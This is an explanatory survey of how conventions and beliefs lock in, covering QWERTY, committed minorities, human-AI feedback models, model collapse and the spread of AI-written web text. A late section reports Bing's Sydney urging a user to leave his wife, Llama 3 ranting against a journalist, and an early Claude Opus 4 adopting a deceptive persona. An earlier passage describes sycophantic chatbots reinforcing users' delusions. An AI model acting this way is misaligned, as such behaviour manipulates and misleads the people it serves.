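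Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts secretly inverted the popularity chart. Most songs kept much of their false popularity or unpopularity, but the very best ones recovered over time. However, a listener gives up almost nothing by downloading a song, and an unpopular song is just as pleasant to listen to, whereas a language is much less useful when few people speak it.

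### The QWERTY dispute

The standard typewriter keyboard is the most famous example of a convention that is supposedly bad but that a population is stuck with. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a machine whose type bars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Its inventor, Christopher Sholes, rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and Remington took over manufacturing it in 1873. By 1880 the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival designs had no type bars to jam.

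Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers used Remington's layout from the start. Offices bought machines that typists could already use, and typists in turn learned the layout that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY too, because changing a machine had become cheap while retraining a typist was still expensive. By the same reasoning, AI companies should often fit their products to people's existing habits, at least while that costs less than retraining customers.

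David also repeated claims that August Dvorak's 1930s keyboard layout was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), concluding that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. In a wartime US Navy study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout sped up from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 who practised on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the study calculated the two groups' speeds differently, which favoured Dvorak's layout. Dvorak owned the patent and, according to a later investigator, ran the experiment himself.

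Earle Strong ran a more careful test of the Dvorak keyboard layout for the US government in the 1950s. His ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. After that they improved more slowly than matched colleagues who were practising on QWERTY.

Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis showed that retraining wouldn't pay, but they never answered David's account of how typing lessons made QWERTY the standard. The ergonomic studies they cite found that Dvorak's advantage was no more than 2 to 6 percent, while the ergonomist Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) argues that in 1873 the layout was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem. So early history probably did determine which keyboard people use, though QWERTY's disadvantage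 appears fairly small.

In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for laboratory markets that got stuck with a much worse option and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Britain's small coal wagons are a better example of this than QWERTY. Puffert cites one historian's estimate that replacing the wagons and their associated equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most had gone. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

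### The point at which switching pays

A short calculation shows how many people have to move before the rest will follow. Suppose two people who meet both gain *a* if they use the new convention and *b* if they use the old one, and get nothing if they differ. If a share *p* of the people someone meets use the new convention, she can expect *ap* from using it and *b*(1 − *p*) from staying with the old one. She gains by switching when

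*ap* > *b*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If the new convention is twice as good (*a* = 2, *b* = 1), the threshold is one third. Below that, each person does better by keeping the old convention, although everyone would be better off if they all switched.

AI systems can shift this threshold a long way. Suppose that half of everyone's interactions are with AI systems that always use the old convention. If a share *q* of people switch to the new one, only *q*/2 of anyone's interactions use it. That fraction must exceed one third for the others to gain by following, so more than two thirds of people must switch first. If AI accounts for two thirds of interactions or more, the new convention never works better than the old one, even if every human adopts it.

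Now suppose the companies retrain their systems to use the new convention. Half of all interactions change at once, which is above the one-third threshold, so everybody gains by switching. Retraining could also spread a worse convention. If the new one is only half as good as the old (*a* = 1, *b* = 2), the threshold is two thirds. With the AI half already converted, it would be enough for one third of the people to switch, and everyone else would follow.

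The illustration assumes that people care equally about all their interactions, which is doubtful. Someone may not mind a mismatch with a customer-service bot but mind very much about one with her friends. The illustration also assumes that AI systems either stay fixed or change suddenly, when many will adapt gradually to their users. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden shift in what suited users' society. Users recovered most slowly when an assistant pulled them strongly towards their past values and updated slowly. Faster updating removed much of the delay.

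### Why chance alone is slow

In principle, a convention could also break by accident. The economist Peyton Young showed this in 1993 with a model in which people usually choose what would have worked best against a sample of recent behaviour, but occasionally choose at random. Eventually, enough people deviate at once that the rest switch too. If deviations are rare, then in the very long run the population spends nearly all its time at whichever convention is harder to dislodge. In the example above, that is the better one, because more than a third of people must deviate to reach it and more than two thirds to leave it.

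But the wait can be very long. In a group of 30 people who respond to what everyone did in the previous round, each with a 5 percent chance of deviating, at least 11 must deviate in the same round to pass the one-third threshold. That happens about once in nine million rounds, or once in about 25,000 years at one round a day. With 60 people, the wait is about 190,000 times longer.

The wait for a population to switch to a better convention is much shorter when people deal mainly with a few neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose people stand in a ring, each interacting only with the person on either side, and prefer the better convention once more than a third of their interactions use it. If two neighbours adopt it together, half of each one's interactions now match, so neither wants to go back. The same is true of the people next to them, who switch too, and the change spreads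 round the ring. A small cluster can therefore start a change that would take a third of a well-mixed population. AI systems that bring the same habits to everyone would make the population better mixed and remove some of this advantage.

### Committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could deliberately change an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the participants met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

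In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the group, an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent confederates, most participants adopted it. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate adopted the new name.

The simple threshold would be one half, because both names paid the same. A quarter was enough because people judged by limited experience. The participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 12 meetings. If a quarter of partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of the last 12 used it is about 1.4 percent. If 15 percent use it, the chance is about 0.07 percent. People therefore see a misleading majority about twenty times as often with the larger minority, and each person who switches makes the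 next one more likely.

Centola and colleagues don't regard the 25 percent threshold as universal. Nobody in the experiment had grown up with the old name or felt insulted by the new one. Their model predicts that a mild bias towards the established convention would raise the threshold only slightly, but this prediction doesn't cover people who regard a practice as sacred.

### Conventions among language models

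AI agents can form conventions with no people involved. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a similar game, with each agent picking one of ten letters. An agent saw its last five rounds and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. Its instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four language models, every agent was using the same letter by about the 15th round, and the fourth took longer.

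The researchers also ran a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each letter about equally often, yet M became the convention in all 40 runs with two of the models, in 36 with a third and in 26 with the fourth. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 51 percent of the time on their first move and 56 percent by their third, because they responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this bias.

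It also affected how easily the conventions broke. The researchers started each population on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The number they needed varied enormously:

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
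| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 agents that started on Q abandoned it without any outside push. If agents like these handled much of a society's correspondence, some human conventions might be easy to restore among them and others very hard, for reasons unrelated to what anyone wanted. But the experiments used old models choosing between meaningless letters, and each population ran on a single model. The percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the differences between models suggest that no single tipping point will apply to all of them.

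### Getting out of a collective trap

Network effects can keep people using something they would prefer not to exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues demonstrated this with American university students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, users would need $59 to give up their TikTok accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on, and $47 to give up Instagram. But the average user would pay $28 to have the TikTok accounts of students across the university deactivated, including their own, and $10 for the same on Instagram.

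These students used the platforms partly because being the only one absent was worse. They had not come to approve of their situation in the way Sahoo fears. High usage is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped wanting an alternative, and the same caution applies to counts of AI users. However, the sums come from students considering a one-month break, and they might value a permanent shutdown differently.

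A government can break a locked-in convention by making everyone switch at once. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament later decided to switch to the right anyway, partly because neighbouring countries drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Early on 3 September 1967, traffic stopped, changed sides and set off again. The change required an authority that could bind every driver, but no tipping point and apparently no majority in favour. Retraining widely used AI systems would have a similar effect, except that a company would normally make the decision.

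Footbinding in China ended with much less central control. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families had bound their daughters' feet for centuries because men's families expected it, so a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried. From the 1870s, reformers formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise created potential husbands for the daughters, so families could stop without that risk. In Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, footbinding fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero by 1919, according to figures Mackie cites.

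Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates later offered a different explanation, based on interviews with elderly village women. They argue that foot-binding kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it died out when factory textiles made this work unprofitable. If so, the payoffs had changed, and the pledges may deserve less credit for ending the practice. Either way, families could stop binding feet without learning anything new, whereas people who wanted to bring back a difficult craft would need teachers as well as a pledge.

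Some American parents use the same method to delay giving their children smartphones. Those who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge promise to wait until at least the end of eighth grade, but the promise takes effect only when ten families in the child's grade at school have signed.

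## Models of people and AI systems learning from each other

People may keep a convention because they would lose something by abandoning it, but they may keep a belief simply because everyone they consult seems to confirm it. Companies train chatbots partly on what people write and which answers they prefer, and people then take advice from the chatbots. If nobody keeps track of where a belief came from, a person can mistake her own opinion, repeated back to her, for independent support.

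*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and AI systems learning from each other will eventually lead populations to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. The paper presents a mathematical model, a simulation and a test on real conversations.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a hundred people and one AI system are trying to estimate the same number, such as how many hours a day a newborn sleeps. In every round, each makes a noisy measurement that is right on average. Each has a private belief, which is the average of their own measurements so far, and an aggregate belief, which also includes what they have received from others. The AI system receives every person's aggregate belief, and each person receives the AI system's. In the basic version, people don't talk to one another.

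The error lies in how they combine these beliefs. A person treats the AI system's estimate as fresh evidence, although her own earlier estimate is already part of it. The AI system does the same with hers. Confidence therefore follows the rule

new confidence = own evidence so far + trust × confidence heard.

Let *x* be the weight that the AI system gives to each person's stated confidence, and *y* the weight that each person gives to the AI system's. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. With *N* participants, a trip from the *N* − 1 people to the AI system and back multiplies confidence by (*N* − 1)*xy*. The beliefs lock in if this factor is above 1, because the feedback grows with each trip, but if it is below 1 the feedback fades and the participants eventually reach the truth. With *N* = 101, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in,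 even though both sides are then discounting almost nine tenths of the confidence they hear.

If both weights are 0.11, for example, confidence grows by about 10 percent a round, or nearly 14,000-fold over 100 rounds, while a person's own evidence grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. In the long run, each round's measurements count about 9 percent less than those of the round before, so the noise in the earliest ones largely determines the outcome. If the true number changed after round 100, the shared belief would move less than 0.01 percent of the way towards the new value.

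The printed theorem mistakenly uses the symbol for private beliefs, but its proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate beliefs. Private beliefs always approach the truth because each is an average of more and more unbiased measurements. The corrected theorem is that the aggregate beliefs have zero probability of converging to the truth when (*N* − 1)*xy* is above 1 and are certain to converge to it otherwise.

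A "false" belief here is any belief that is not exactly right. In the example, the locked-in belief would typically be off by about 3 percent of the noise in a single measurement, because the early errors of a hundred people mostly cancel out. With both weights at 1, it would be off by roughly 10 percent of that noise. The model assumes that people's errors are independent. If their early mistakes had a common source, such as a popular book that got the number wrong, the error could be much larger. The more worrying result is that people stop responding to evidence.

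A fairly small loss of trust would also undo this lock-in. If both weights fall from 0.11 to 0.09 after round 100, the echo fades, and by about round 165 people's own evidence counts for as much as the old belief. By round 200 it counts for about fifty times as much. Everyone still has the private evidence needed to undo the lock-in, but people who agree with the AI system and feel very sure of themselves have no obvious reason to trust it less.

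### The simulation and the WildChat test

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents with the language model GPT-4.1 Nano and gave them opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Another copy of the model played an authority that saw the agents' opinions and told them its own, and the agents then updated theirs. A separate model scored every opinion from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg run, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. On all four topics, the agents ended near one extreme.

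The agents agreed partly because of their instructions, which said that the authority had expertise and that the agents were keen to update and must take an unambiguous stance. All the agents also ran on the same model, so its leanings may have influenced them, as happened in Ashery and colleagues' letter game. The agents received no new evidence, so the simulation shows them coming to agree but can't show whether they would hold on to a belief despite evidence against it. Qiu and colleagues list that as future work.

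The test on real conversations used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

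If the loop narrows what people think about, diversity should fall over time. For these value-laden concepts, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell in both groups.

They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever the site switched to a new version of a model, because the new version would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1 percent of users, adjusting for the date, language and other differences. All six regressions suggested that version switches lowered diversity, but only two results were significant, and the result for the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

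This is weak evidence for lock-in. The measure tracks which subjects people raise, and two people who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views. A new version may also attract different questions because it is better at different tasks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred.

Diversity can also fall without any feedback loop. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, collected short stories and scientific hypotheses that people had produced alone or with AI, along with some that AI had produced alone. They then calculated the diversity of a population in which a share *x* uses AI:

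diversity = (1 − *x*)² × *D*(human) + *x*² × *D*(AI) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *D*(between),

where the three *D* terms are the average difference between two works made without AI, between two made with it, and between one of each. Diversity generally fell as *x* rose, most steeply if users simply copied the AI's answer. More varied AI systems reduced the loss. Nothing in this formula depends on the past, so if *x* returned to zero, all the diversity would come back. A drop in diversity like the one in WildChat could therefore be an early sign of lock-in or something that disappears when people stop using the tool.

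### Assistants that trail behind their users

The Google DeepMind model by Tomašev and colleagues, in which a personal assistant pulls each user towards her past values, produces a different kind of persistence. Let *V* be the user's values, *M* the assistant's picture of them, and *E* the values that suit the society around her. At each step,

*M* changes by λ(*V* − *M*), and

*V* changes by α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*).

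As before, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the assistant's updating speed, and *w* is the user's learning speed. The full model adds small random changes and a pull on the user towards the average of her neighbours, which represents talk between people. If everyone faces the same *E*, this second pull doesn't change the population's average.

Now let *E* move steadily by *v* per step. Eventually *V* and *M* move at the same speed, each some distance behind. For the assistant, λ(*V* − *M*) = *v*, so it trails the user by *v*/λ. For the user, *v* = −α*v*/λ + *w*(*E* − *V*), which gives

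*E* − *V* = *v*(1 + α/λ)/*w*.

This is the lag in steps given earlier, multiplied by *v*. With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, a user without an assistant trails society by 0.1, or 10 steps. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 raises the gap to 0.5, or 50 steps. But the gap then stays at 0.5, and the user's values keep changing as fast as everyone else's circumstances do.

An assistant that never updates (λ = 0) is another matter. With the same α and *w*, the user's values would move only a third as fast as society's, and the gap would grow without limit. Two of the paper's extensions have a similar effect even though the assistant keeps learning:

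- **Filtering.** If the assistant's picture of the user replaces 90 percent of what she would have learned directly from society, the gap rises from 0.5 to 6.8. If it replaces everything, there is no limit.
- **Fixed company principles.** If set principles pull on the assistant as strongly as the user's own values do, her values move at half the speed of society's and the gap keeps growing. Companies can rewrite their principles, which would let her catch up somewhat.

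In another extension, society also responds to its members. Institutions move towards the population's average values at some rate, and outside pressures drive the rest of the change. With that rate at 0.1, society changes half as fast as it would under the outside pressures alone. Giving everyone the assistant from the example slows it to a sixth. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", though change never stops in their equations.

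Whether slower change is bad depends on the direction of the change. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an anchor to the past could protect people if society were drifting towards, for example, weaker human rights.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the basic version of Qiu and colleagues' model, people don't talk to each other, but the theorem covers any pattern of trust. Adding conversation makes lock-in easier, because people also double-count what they hear from friends. If people give the AI a weight of 0.09 and it gives each of them the same weight, a group of a hundred is below the lock-in threshold. If each person also gives each of two friends a weight of 0.1, the group is just above it. By the same calculation, a village would lock in without AI if each person gave the others' views a total weight above 1. Villagers do change their minds, so they probably give hearsay less weight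 than this, or else something regularly interrupts the feedback loop.

Whether a chatbot with a million users passes the threshold for lock-in depends on how trust changes with the number of users. Weights of 0.001 would be enough. But if the AI system simply averaged its users, it would give each person a weight of a millionth, and lock-in would then require people to trust the AI system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

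**Changing trust.** Qiu and colleagues also prove that lock-in happens when trust varies, provided that it varies slowly and the product stays above 1 by some margin. The proof doesn't cover sudden changes, such as a scandal that makes people abandon a chatbot within a week. In the DeepMind model, users can rely less on an assistant that no longer fits them, or even stop giving it tasks, but it still influences their values as strongly as before. The model therefore probably overstates how hard it is to escape an assistant's influence.

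In Qiu and colleagues' equations, the AI system's measurements are only as good as one person's. A system that can run experiments or check proofs might do far better. Better measurements alone would not prevent lock-in, because confidence compounds and would still outgrow evidence that accumulates steadily. But they would bring the locked-in belief closer to the truth, and they might also give people a reason to check the AI system against something other than one another.

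**Keeping track of sources.** Double counting may be fixable. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to ignore reports that only repeated earlier evidence while still responding to new evidence. After eight repetitions, their estimates had drifted 89 to 91 percent less than those of models with ordinary training. The improvement carried over to a simulated loop in which trust rose and fell with the model's confidence. However, the data were artificial, and the prompts stated which reports came from which, information that most claims on the web lack.

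### How fast an AI system should learn

In the DeepMind model, an assistant that updates faster does less harm. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of their contacts and of a single AI system, which trains on everyone's beliefs.

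Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves. If the majority is twice as large and people are five times as likely to have contacts in their own group, the majority's evidence has 76 percent of the influence on the final consensus even without AI, instead of its fair share of 67 percent. An AI system that updates quickly learns from this distorted mixture and feeds it back. The researchers prove that above a certain updating speed, there is practically no way to weight the training data so that the outcome is better than without AI at every plausible level of segregation and AI use. Below that speed, some weightings achieve this.

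The two results are compatible because the situations differ. A personal assistant that quickly copies its user interferes with her less, while a shared system that quickly copies the crowd amplifies any bias the crowd has. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people always learn better with separate AI systems for separate topics, each trained on the people who know that topic, than with no AI. Replacing those systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Both this result and Nguyen and colleagues' experiments favour variety among AI systems, but through different mechanisms.

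A feedback loop can also form between a chatbot and a single user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a chatbot that picks examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user already holds. The user becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to real chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other explained the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. Over time, the largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. These results are direct evidence of a feedback loop, though in an unusual group of people. The last result also suggests that starting a new conversation would break much of the loop, at least if the chatbot has no memory of the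 old one.

### What a model can show about irreversibility

Whether a change is permanent depends largely on the type of equation. As long as the assistants in the DeepMind model keep learning, the population has a single resting point in any given environment, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that it always returns there, whatever its history. If society stopped changing, recovery would be slow, with the gap in the example eventually halving about every 46 steps, compared with every 7 without an assistant. In Qiu and colleagues' equations, confidence compounds, so above the threshold the effects of early accidents last as long as trust lasts.

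Other models have a tipping point. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how people's ability to reason through new problems and their stored knowledge reinforce each other. If AI use sufficiently reduces how much reasoning adds to knowledge, the stable state in which people have both disappears. Restoring the old conditions would bring that state back, but people whose abilities had already fallen a long way might not return to it. With other settings, the model produces a repeating cycle instead of a collapse.

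A model can therefore show that a mechanism is sufficient for lock-in and which quantities determine whether it happens, but not that those quantities have the necessary values in the world. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate their trust weights from data, and the DeepMind model's default settings are illustrative. The DeepMind model also has no births or deaths, so Tomašev and colleagues limit their conclusions to changes within a generation, which is much shorter than the centuries that matter for most definitions of lock-in.

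The effort people still put into finding things out for themselves is worth measuring. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines an economic model in which good AI advice makes private effort less rewarding, and shared knowledge declines because it depended on that effort. The paper stresses that collapse follows only if people cut their effort sharply. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people never stop making their own measurements, so a fall in trust is enough to free them. If they had stopped, they would have only their old evidence and could not notice that the world had changed since they collected it.

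## Training on AI-made text and the loss of human baselines

AI systems can also run short of fresh evidence. Developers train language models largely on web text, and earlier models now write a growing share of it. Recursive training, training AI systems on material that earlier AI systems produced or shaped, could make rare cultural variants disappear from the models. It could also leave people without a human baseline, a record or sample of human culture free of AI influence, which they need to measure what has changed.

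### How copies of copies lose rare variants

Suppose one letter in a thousand ends with "I remain your affectionate nephew". A model learns from a random sample of 1,000 letters and writes 1,000 new ones with the same mix of endings as the sample, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that the first sample doesn't include the phrase is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If it doesn't, neither the first model nor any later model in the chain will write the phrase.

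If the phrase survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53 percent after two rounds and 84 percent after ten, even though the process isn't biased against it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that one variant eventually replaces all the others, and that each variant's chance of doing so equals its original frequency, which is 0.1 percent for this phrase.

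Real language models, by contrast, give a tiny probability to almost any phrase, so a lost one could reappear by chance. But developers often set models to favour likely wordings, which makes rare ones disappear faster than they would by chance alone.

Whether a variant is at risk also depends on the size of the sample. In a billion letters, the phrase would turn up about a million times and be safe for a very long time. In a large dataset, the variants at risk are those with only a handful of copies, such as a village's name for a tool, recorded on three web pages.

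Losing all but one variant takes far longer. With 1,000 letters and two equally common endings, it would take about 1,400 rounds on average for one ending to replace the other. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, note that this time grows in proportion to the amount of data. Applying the simple model literally, they estimate that people could train trillions of models on the public web's text before noticing the start of a total collapse.

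A little original data can reverse the loss. If 100 of the 1,000 letters in each round come from the original population, each round has a 9.5 percent chance of bringing the affectionate nephew back. The loss is permanent only if nobody has access to the original letters.

### The dispute over model collapse

Model collapse usually means that successive models get worse as each is trained on its predecessor's output, though researchers disagree about how much worse they must get for the term to apply. Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

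Their abstract calls the resulting defects irreversible. But in a second version of the experiment, they mixed a random tenth of the original data into every round, and performance fell only slightly. So the defects were irreversible for successive models no longer trained on the original articles, though the researchers still had those articles.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They trained small language models on children's stories and compared two procedures. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, errors rose from round to round. When the output was simply added to everything that already existed, errors stayed level or fell. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment was about keeping the first dataset, whoever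 wrote it.)

A simple linear model shows why keeping earlier data helps. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds as much squared error as the first, so after ten rounds the squared error is ten times as large as after one. If the data accumulate, the dataset from round *i* is 1/*i* of the total, and it adds 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first round. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first round's squared error, which never exceeds about 1.64 times, however many rounds follow.

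This is a good answer to the fear that future models will be useless, but it is less reassuring about rare variants, because the average error can stay low while unusual cases vanish. In the same paper, image models trained on accumulating pictures of faces still produced both men and women but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories.

Much of the later argument has been about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. Two teams disagreed about the same graph, in which a model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other denied it because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare material. They don't know how much will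 be lost or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this assessment isn't independent of them.

Researchers also disagree on substance, including whether keeping real data in the training mix prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites the claim that accumulating data only delays collapse, and a result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that image-generating diffusion models keep drifting when only a tenth of each round's data is fresh. A tenth was nearly enough for Shumailov and colleagues' language model, so there may be no single safe proportion.

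By 2026 there was fair agreement on the two extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data and avoidable when the share of real data stays high enough. Developers can also change the training method. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes one that ignores words the model is already very confident about, and reports that models trained this way tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse begins. But *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which system generated the data, or has labels for it. A large AI company can meet at least the first condition, while a linguist who downloads a million web pages probably can't meet any of them.

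### Loops between models that don't learn

Variety can also shrink without retraining, when AI systems repeatedly work from one another's output. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had an image generator draw a picture from a prompt and a second system describe the picture, then used the description as the next prompt. They ran this loop 700 times, starting from 100 varied prompts at each of seven randomness settings, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

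One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents. It moved to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended in a luxurious red room. The final descriptions from all 700 runs fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. More randomness made the pictures change more from one round to the next, but they still ended up at these motifs.

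The number 12 is less precise than it sounds, because the sorting method will divide any collection into groups, and some of these are as broad as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The describing system also had instructions to use "vivid, artistic terms" and no more than 50 words, which seems likely to favour dramatic subjects such as storms and cathedrals over ordinary ones. Still, the loops converged with other combinations of models. The choice of describing system explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the content changed per round, and the choice of image generator only 0.2 percent.

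Text behaves similarly. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 20 human texts, including scientific abstracts, were passed along chains of 50 language-model agents. Each agent had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers then fitted a line predicting a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the original. They measured how strongly the chain pulled texts toward a common value as 1 minus the slope of that line. At a strength of 1, every text ends up at the same value, while at 0 the original differences remain.

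The pull was strongest when agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it, so texts became more alike when agents had more freedom. Rude language disappeared almost immediately. But the models differed in how they changed other properties, such as length, with some making texts shorter and others making them longer. A single exchange was also a poor guide to later results. In one comparison, Mistral's model was less toxic than a Llama model at first, but after nine steps the Llama model was much less toxic.

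The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in 1932 that people passing stories along a chain also distort them towards what they expect. Neither of the AI experiments had a human chain for comparison, so they can't show that machines do this more than people. They are also only indirect evidence about permanence, because the models didn't learn anything during the loops and anyone could start again with a new picture. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, some image loops that ran for up to 1,000 rounds suddenly switched from one stock motif to another after several hundred. Such a loop could erase something only if its output replaced the originals in the records that people and models learn from.

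### How Sydney got into later models

Rare variants can persist under recursive training. Bing's Sydney persona was prominent for only a few weeks, yet it resurfaced in later models. In its best-known conversation, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, but by then the transcripts and commentary had spread widely online.

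In 2024, Roose reported that other companies' chatbots seemed to dislike him. When someone asked Meta's Llama 3 about him, it produced a long rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose". The model had presumably learned the association from articles about Sydney, though one rant isn't enough to prove that. If so, people helped pass it from one model to another. Journalists and users spread the Sydney persona because it was strange, which gave an unusual episode far more weight in the training data than thousands of polite conversations that nobody posted.

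A similar leak happened with Claude Opus 4. In its 2025 report on the model, Anthropic said an early version sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from research transcripts that had got into its training data. Anthropic largely removed the behaviour with further training. Developers can thus suppress a persona without erasing the text that describes it, but while that text remains, they may have to repeat the training for each new model.

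### How much of the web is AI-made

Estimates of AI text on the web have risen since Pew found that about a tenth of English pages showed signs of AI authorship in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive, Common Crawl, and estimates that 24 percent contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

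For English pages alone, Visokay and colleagues' figure is 33 percent, more than three times Pew Research Center's, although both teams used the same open detector of AI text. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes, added a second detector for English, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. These choices presumably explain much of the gap, but it is uncomfortably large. Both studies found AI text to be much more common on commercial sites than on university or government ones.

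Estimates for new pages are closer together. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had written or helped to write about 35 percent of newly published websites by the first half of 2025. Pew Research Center's figure for pages published after ChatGPT's release matches this, but Pew could date only the 10 to 15 percent of pages that carry a publication date in their code, and those aren't a random sample.

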